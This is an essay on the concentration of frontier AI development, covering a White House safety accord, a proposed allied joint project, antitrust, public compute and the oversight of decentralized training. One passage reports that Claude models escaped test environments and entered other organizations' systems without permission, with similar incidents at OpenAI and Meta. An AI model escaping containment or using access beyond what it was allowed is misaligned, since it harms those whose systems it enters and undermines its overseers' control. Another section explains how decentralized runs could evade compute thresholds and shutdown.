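OpenAI has proposed a speed limit based on pre-training loss, which Anthropic considers a poor measure. The leaders have so far agreed on something weaker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a White House accord on September 29. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and supervision by an independent board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties and does not limit capability.

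The companies met with officials on December 3 and agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord also commits them to regular meetings on safety standards and raises the possibility of turning its measures into law. Smaller developers could then have to follow rules that six large companies wrote to suit themselves, unless lawmakers consult others first.

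### One joint project

A few writers want to go much further and combine frontier development in one organization. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership in which the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies would share the cost of one huge computing cluster in the United States. It would start with a pilot project, grow if that succeeded, and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects. Chip makers could sell their best chips to the partnership first, or even exclusively, for a certain period.

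Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, compares the proposal with a private and a purely national project, and ranks the three from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

| Property | Private companies | One country | US and allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely accepted as legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Careful about accidents | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to start a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
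| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These ranks are his own judgments. He prefers the allied project mainly because several governments would watch one another. A president could hardly prepare a secret attack with a system whose training schedule and test results the allies knew. A clear lead over China would also give the project time for careful testing.

He acknowledges the project's drawbacks. Voting by consensus could paralyze it, so he expects the US government to make the decisions and consult the others. More partners also mean more potential spies. Security against foreign states would require intrusive background checks and work in windowless rooms, which would slow research and drive people away. Secrecy also suppresses debate, and he blames it in part for Cold War panics such as the imaginary "missile gap". The fighter jet program he uses as a model is notorious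 for delays and cost overruns.

The allies' strongest protection would be their right to leave the project. But Belfield himself doubts that they could build a credible one of their own, because those in East Asia depend on the United States for defense. If they also had to give up access to new chips, leaving would be even harder. The American government could then ignore them, and the project would be vulnerable to the seizure of power that Davidson and colleagues worry about.

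The case for the project also rests on Belfield's expectation that a frontier training run would cost $10–100 billion within a decade, which only a few companies or governments could afford. The most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Belfield writes that the proposal would be much less attractive if algorithms or training across distant sites improved a lot. Both have improved, although no decentralized run has come close to frontier scale. For now, the case for the project has to rest mainly on its promised safety benefits.

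### Is it safer to have few developers?

One safety argument for concentration is that a company with a secure lead can spend another month testing, while one with close rivals has a reason to cut its testing short. Another is that regulators can inspect a few companies more easily than hundreds. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of equipment on the international control list for nuclear exports has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

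Fewer developers also means fewer chances for a disastrous mistake. If each of n developers has an independent probability p of causing a disaster in a given year, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 2%, this is about 10% for five developers and 61% for 47, the number of language model developers that the OECD counted in April 2026. Most of those 47 have weaker models, so their individual risk should be lower, but the combined risk still rises with the number of developers.

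For other dangers, having more developers lowers the risk. Suppose a widely used training method has a hidden flaw, each team has a 20% chance of missing it, and a team that finds it warns the rest. The chance that five independent teams all miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. That chance is higher if the teams use the same tests, because they tend to miss the same things.

Whether it is safer to have few developers or many depends on which danger is greater. If a model can help amateurs make a biological weapon, having few developers is safer because even one careless developer is dangerous. Having many people who can look for flaws is safer when a model has a subtle one that nobody inside the company has noticed. Having many developers also helps if a model's own developer or government abuses it, as long as the others are strong enough to resist.

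Large companies have not proved especially safe. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 had security likely to stop a criminal gang from stealing its model weights. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. These companies test and disclose more than most, so their records may look worse than those of companies that disclose less.

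The June action against Anthropic is an example of a single point of failure. One letter left every Fable user without the model for 19 days. Customers who could switch to another developer's model were affected much less than they would have been if there had been only one developer.

Konwinski takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but rejects concentration as the answer. He argues that safety comes from correcting errors, and that medicine and aviation became safer because capable people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. But aviation also suggests that a concentrated industry can be safe. Two companies build most of the world's large airliners, and flying is very safe, partly because independent investigators examine accidents and publish their findings.

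Outsiders can scrutinize AI even when few developers build it, provided they have access to the models, enough compute to study them and the right to publish what they learn. A government could demand such access from a concentrated industry. But researchers who study a closed model usually depend on its developer's goodwill, whereas airliner makers can't silence investigators by cutting off their access.

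### A research commons and public compute

Konwinski proposes a well-funded "research commons" as the solution to this dependence. It would bring together leading researchers from many institutions and give them frontier-scale compute, access to the best models and engineering support. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He compares it to the internet, which stayed open because particular people chose to build it on protocols anyone could use, even though telecom companies would have gained from closing it.

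The comparison is weaker for development than for research, because a protocol costs almost nothing to adopt, while each new generation of frontier models costs a great deal. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest laboratories. He hopes that its researchers, having fewer resources, would turn to new designs and safety methods that the laboratories overlook. Under this plan, the commons could check frontier models and spread knowledge about them without having to build the most advanced ones itself.

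Money isn't the main obstacle for governments that want to fund a competitor. Belfield mentions 2024 proposals for the European Union to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. That would be €14–20 billion a year, more than the roughly $12 billion a year that Anthropic spends on compute for research and internal use. This could pay for one serious competitor, but if the money were spread over 27 countries and hundreds of projects, each project would have about as much as a small company.

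Public compute would reduce concentration in development, but not in chips, since governments also buy from Nvidia. A government that rents its capacity from a hyperscaler may even strengthen that company's position. Ownership alone doesn't make a public cluster independent. Someone still has to decide who gets the machines, as with Europe's JUPITER and the donated chips behind Marin. A public cluster does more for pluralism if an independent body makes that decision rather than a minister.

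### Cloud contracts, antitrust and access

Contracts between developers and cloud companies can concentrate the industry without any merger. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission found that large partnerships of this kind gave cloud companies some exclusive rights and required developers to spend much of the money they received on their partner's cloud. Cloud companies have a legitimate reason to want such terms, because they spend billions on data centers before developers pay to use them.

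Strict exclusivity has since become less important. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's only cloud supplier in 2025, and Anthropic's models are available on all three of the largest clouds. Long commitments have partly replaced exclusivity. Anthropic has promised suppliers at least $475 billion, and chips reserved for one developer for years are as unavailable to a newcomer as chips under an exclusive contract.

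Antitrust authorities can ban exclusive terms, block mergers and examine hiring deals like Microsoft's with Inflection. In September 2025 a federal judge barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app as well as its search engine, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. But the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, a sign that courts are reluctant to break companies up.

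Breaking up a developer might not increase the number of companies at the frontier. In the earlier example, staying there costs $10 billion a year. If a court split a developer that earns $15 billion above its running costs into two equal companies, each would have $7.5 billion, and both would fall behind. Antitrust can keep the number of developers from falling below what the market can support, but it can't fund additional ones. It is more promising where one company operates at several levels of the industry. A regulator could, for example, require a cloud company to offer competing AI developers chips on the same terms it gives its own AI division.

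Access rules make it easier for customers to leave a supplier. In the hospital example, an open-weight fallback kept the frontier supplier from charging more than $3 million a year. If moving the hospital's data and software cost the equivalent of $2 million a year, the supplier could charge $5 million. A rule that made moving free would save the hospital up to $2 million a year, even if it never switched. The European Union's Data Act already requires cloud companies to help customers move, and from January 2027 it bans switching fees.

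These rules can make a hospital's records portable, but the hospital would still have to test a second model, because it may respond differently to the same instructions. A right to switch also has little value if only one good model exists.

### Overseeing training without large data centers

Public oversight of frontier training relies partly on concentration. A large training run needs a huge data center, which officials can find, inspect and, in an emergency, order to stop. Several laws and proposals also use a threshold of training compute, often 10²⁶ FLOP, to decide which developers must report to the government.

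Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, explain how oversight weakens if training spreads out. Officials can still question a company that trains across several of its own sites. But when many owners contribute machines to a network without a central operator, there may be no obvious organization to inspect or hold responsible, and nobody who can switch the model off. A run divided among many providers may also look small to each of them, even if the total is above the threshold.

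The danger is not immediate, since Covenant-72B used only about 1/200 of the threshold compute. If the largest decentralized runs keep growing fivefold a year, they would reach the threshold in a little over three years, or in less than two if growth returns to twentyfold. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* cites two researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who consider the fears overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data center compute to train a frontier model, even across several sites, and governments can track their chip purchases. But the growing use of reinforcement learning, which is easier to distribute, could make training harder to monitor.

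Kryś and colleagues recommend better ways to detect training runs split among several providers, including checks on who rents large amounts of compute, monitoring of how customers use it, and security features built into the chips. They also want researchers to estimate how much compute a decentralized network could gather, and suggest putting more emphasis on memory and the links between chips in export controls. They expect controls on chips to remain useful because the new methods don't reduce the number of chips needed, though they change where the chips can be.

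They take no position on whether decentralization is good or bad overall. Decentralization could limit the leading developers' power and allow training on private data that stays with its owner. They suggest judging its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models. If decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defenses keep up, governments may not need to intervene.

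A more urgent problem with the compute threshold is that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it. A rule based on it would therefore miss many models at or near the frontier, even though officials can easily find the company that makes them. Testing what models can do, as the American order does for cyber skills, avoids this problem, but a regulator can test a model only after somebody has trained it and handed it over.

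### Decisions that can and cannot be undone

Uncertainty about all these effects makes it important how easily a government or company could change its mind.

| Decision | How quickly it could be reversed | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a developer to restrict a model | Days or weeks | Customers' doubts about relying on that developer |
| Voluntary testing or a safety accord | Weeks or months | Companies' habits and contacts with officials |
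| Stricter chip export controls | Months | The chip industry China builds in the meantime |
| Long cloud contracts | Years, unless both sides agree | Data centers designed for one developer |
| Merging two developers | Years, usually through the courts | One research team where there were two |
| Selling new chips only to a joint project | Years | Rivals without recent hardware or experienced staff |
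| Publishing weights | Never | Copies that anyone can run |

When officials are unsure whether a model is safe to publish, they have reason to impose a short delay, because they can still allow publication after six months of testing but can't recall the weights if they discover a danger later. The case for a long delay is weaker, because developers behind the leaders could lose customers and staff while they wait, and ending the delay wouldn't bring them back.

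Governments could pay for Belfield's pilot of a joint project and close it after a few years if it disappointed them, as long as other developers could still buy chips. Selling chips only to the project would be much harder to undo, because the companies that could have replaced the project might no longer exist.
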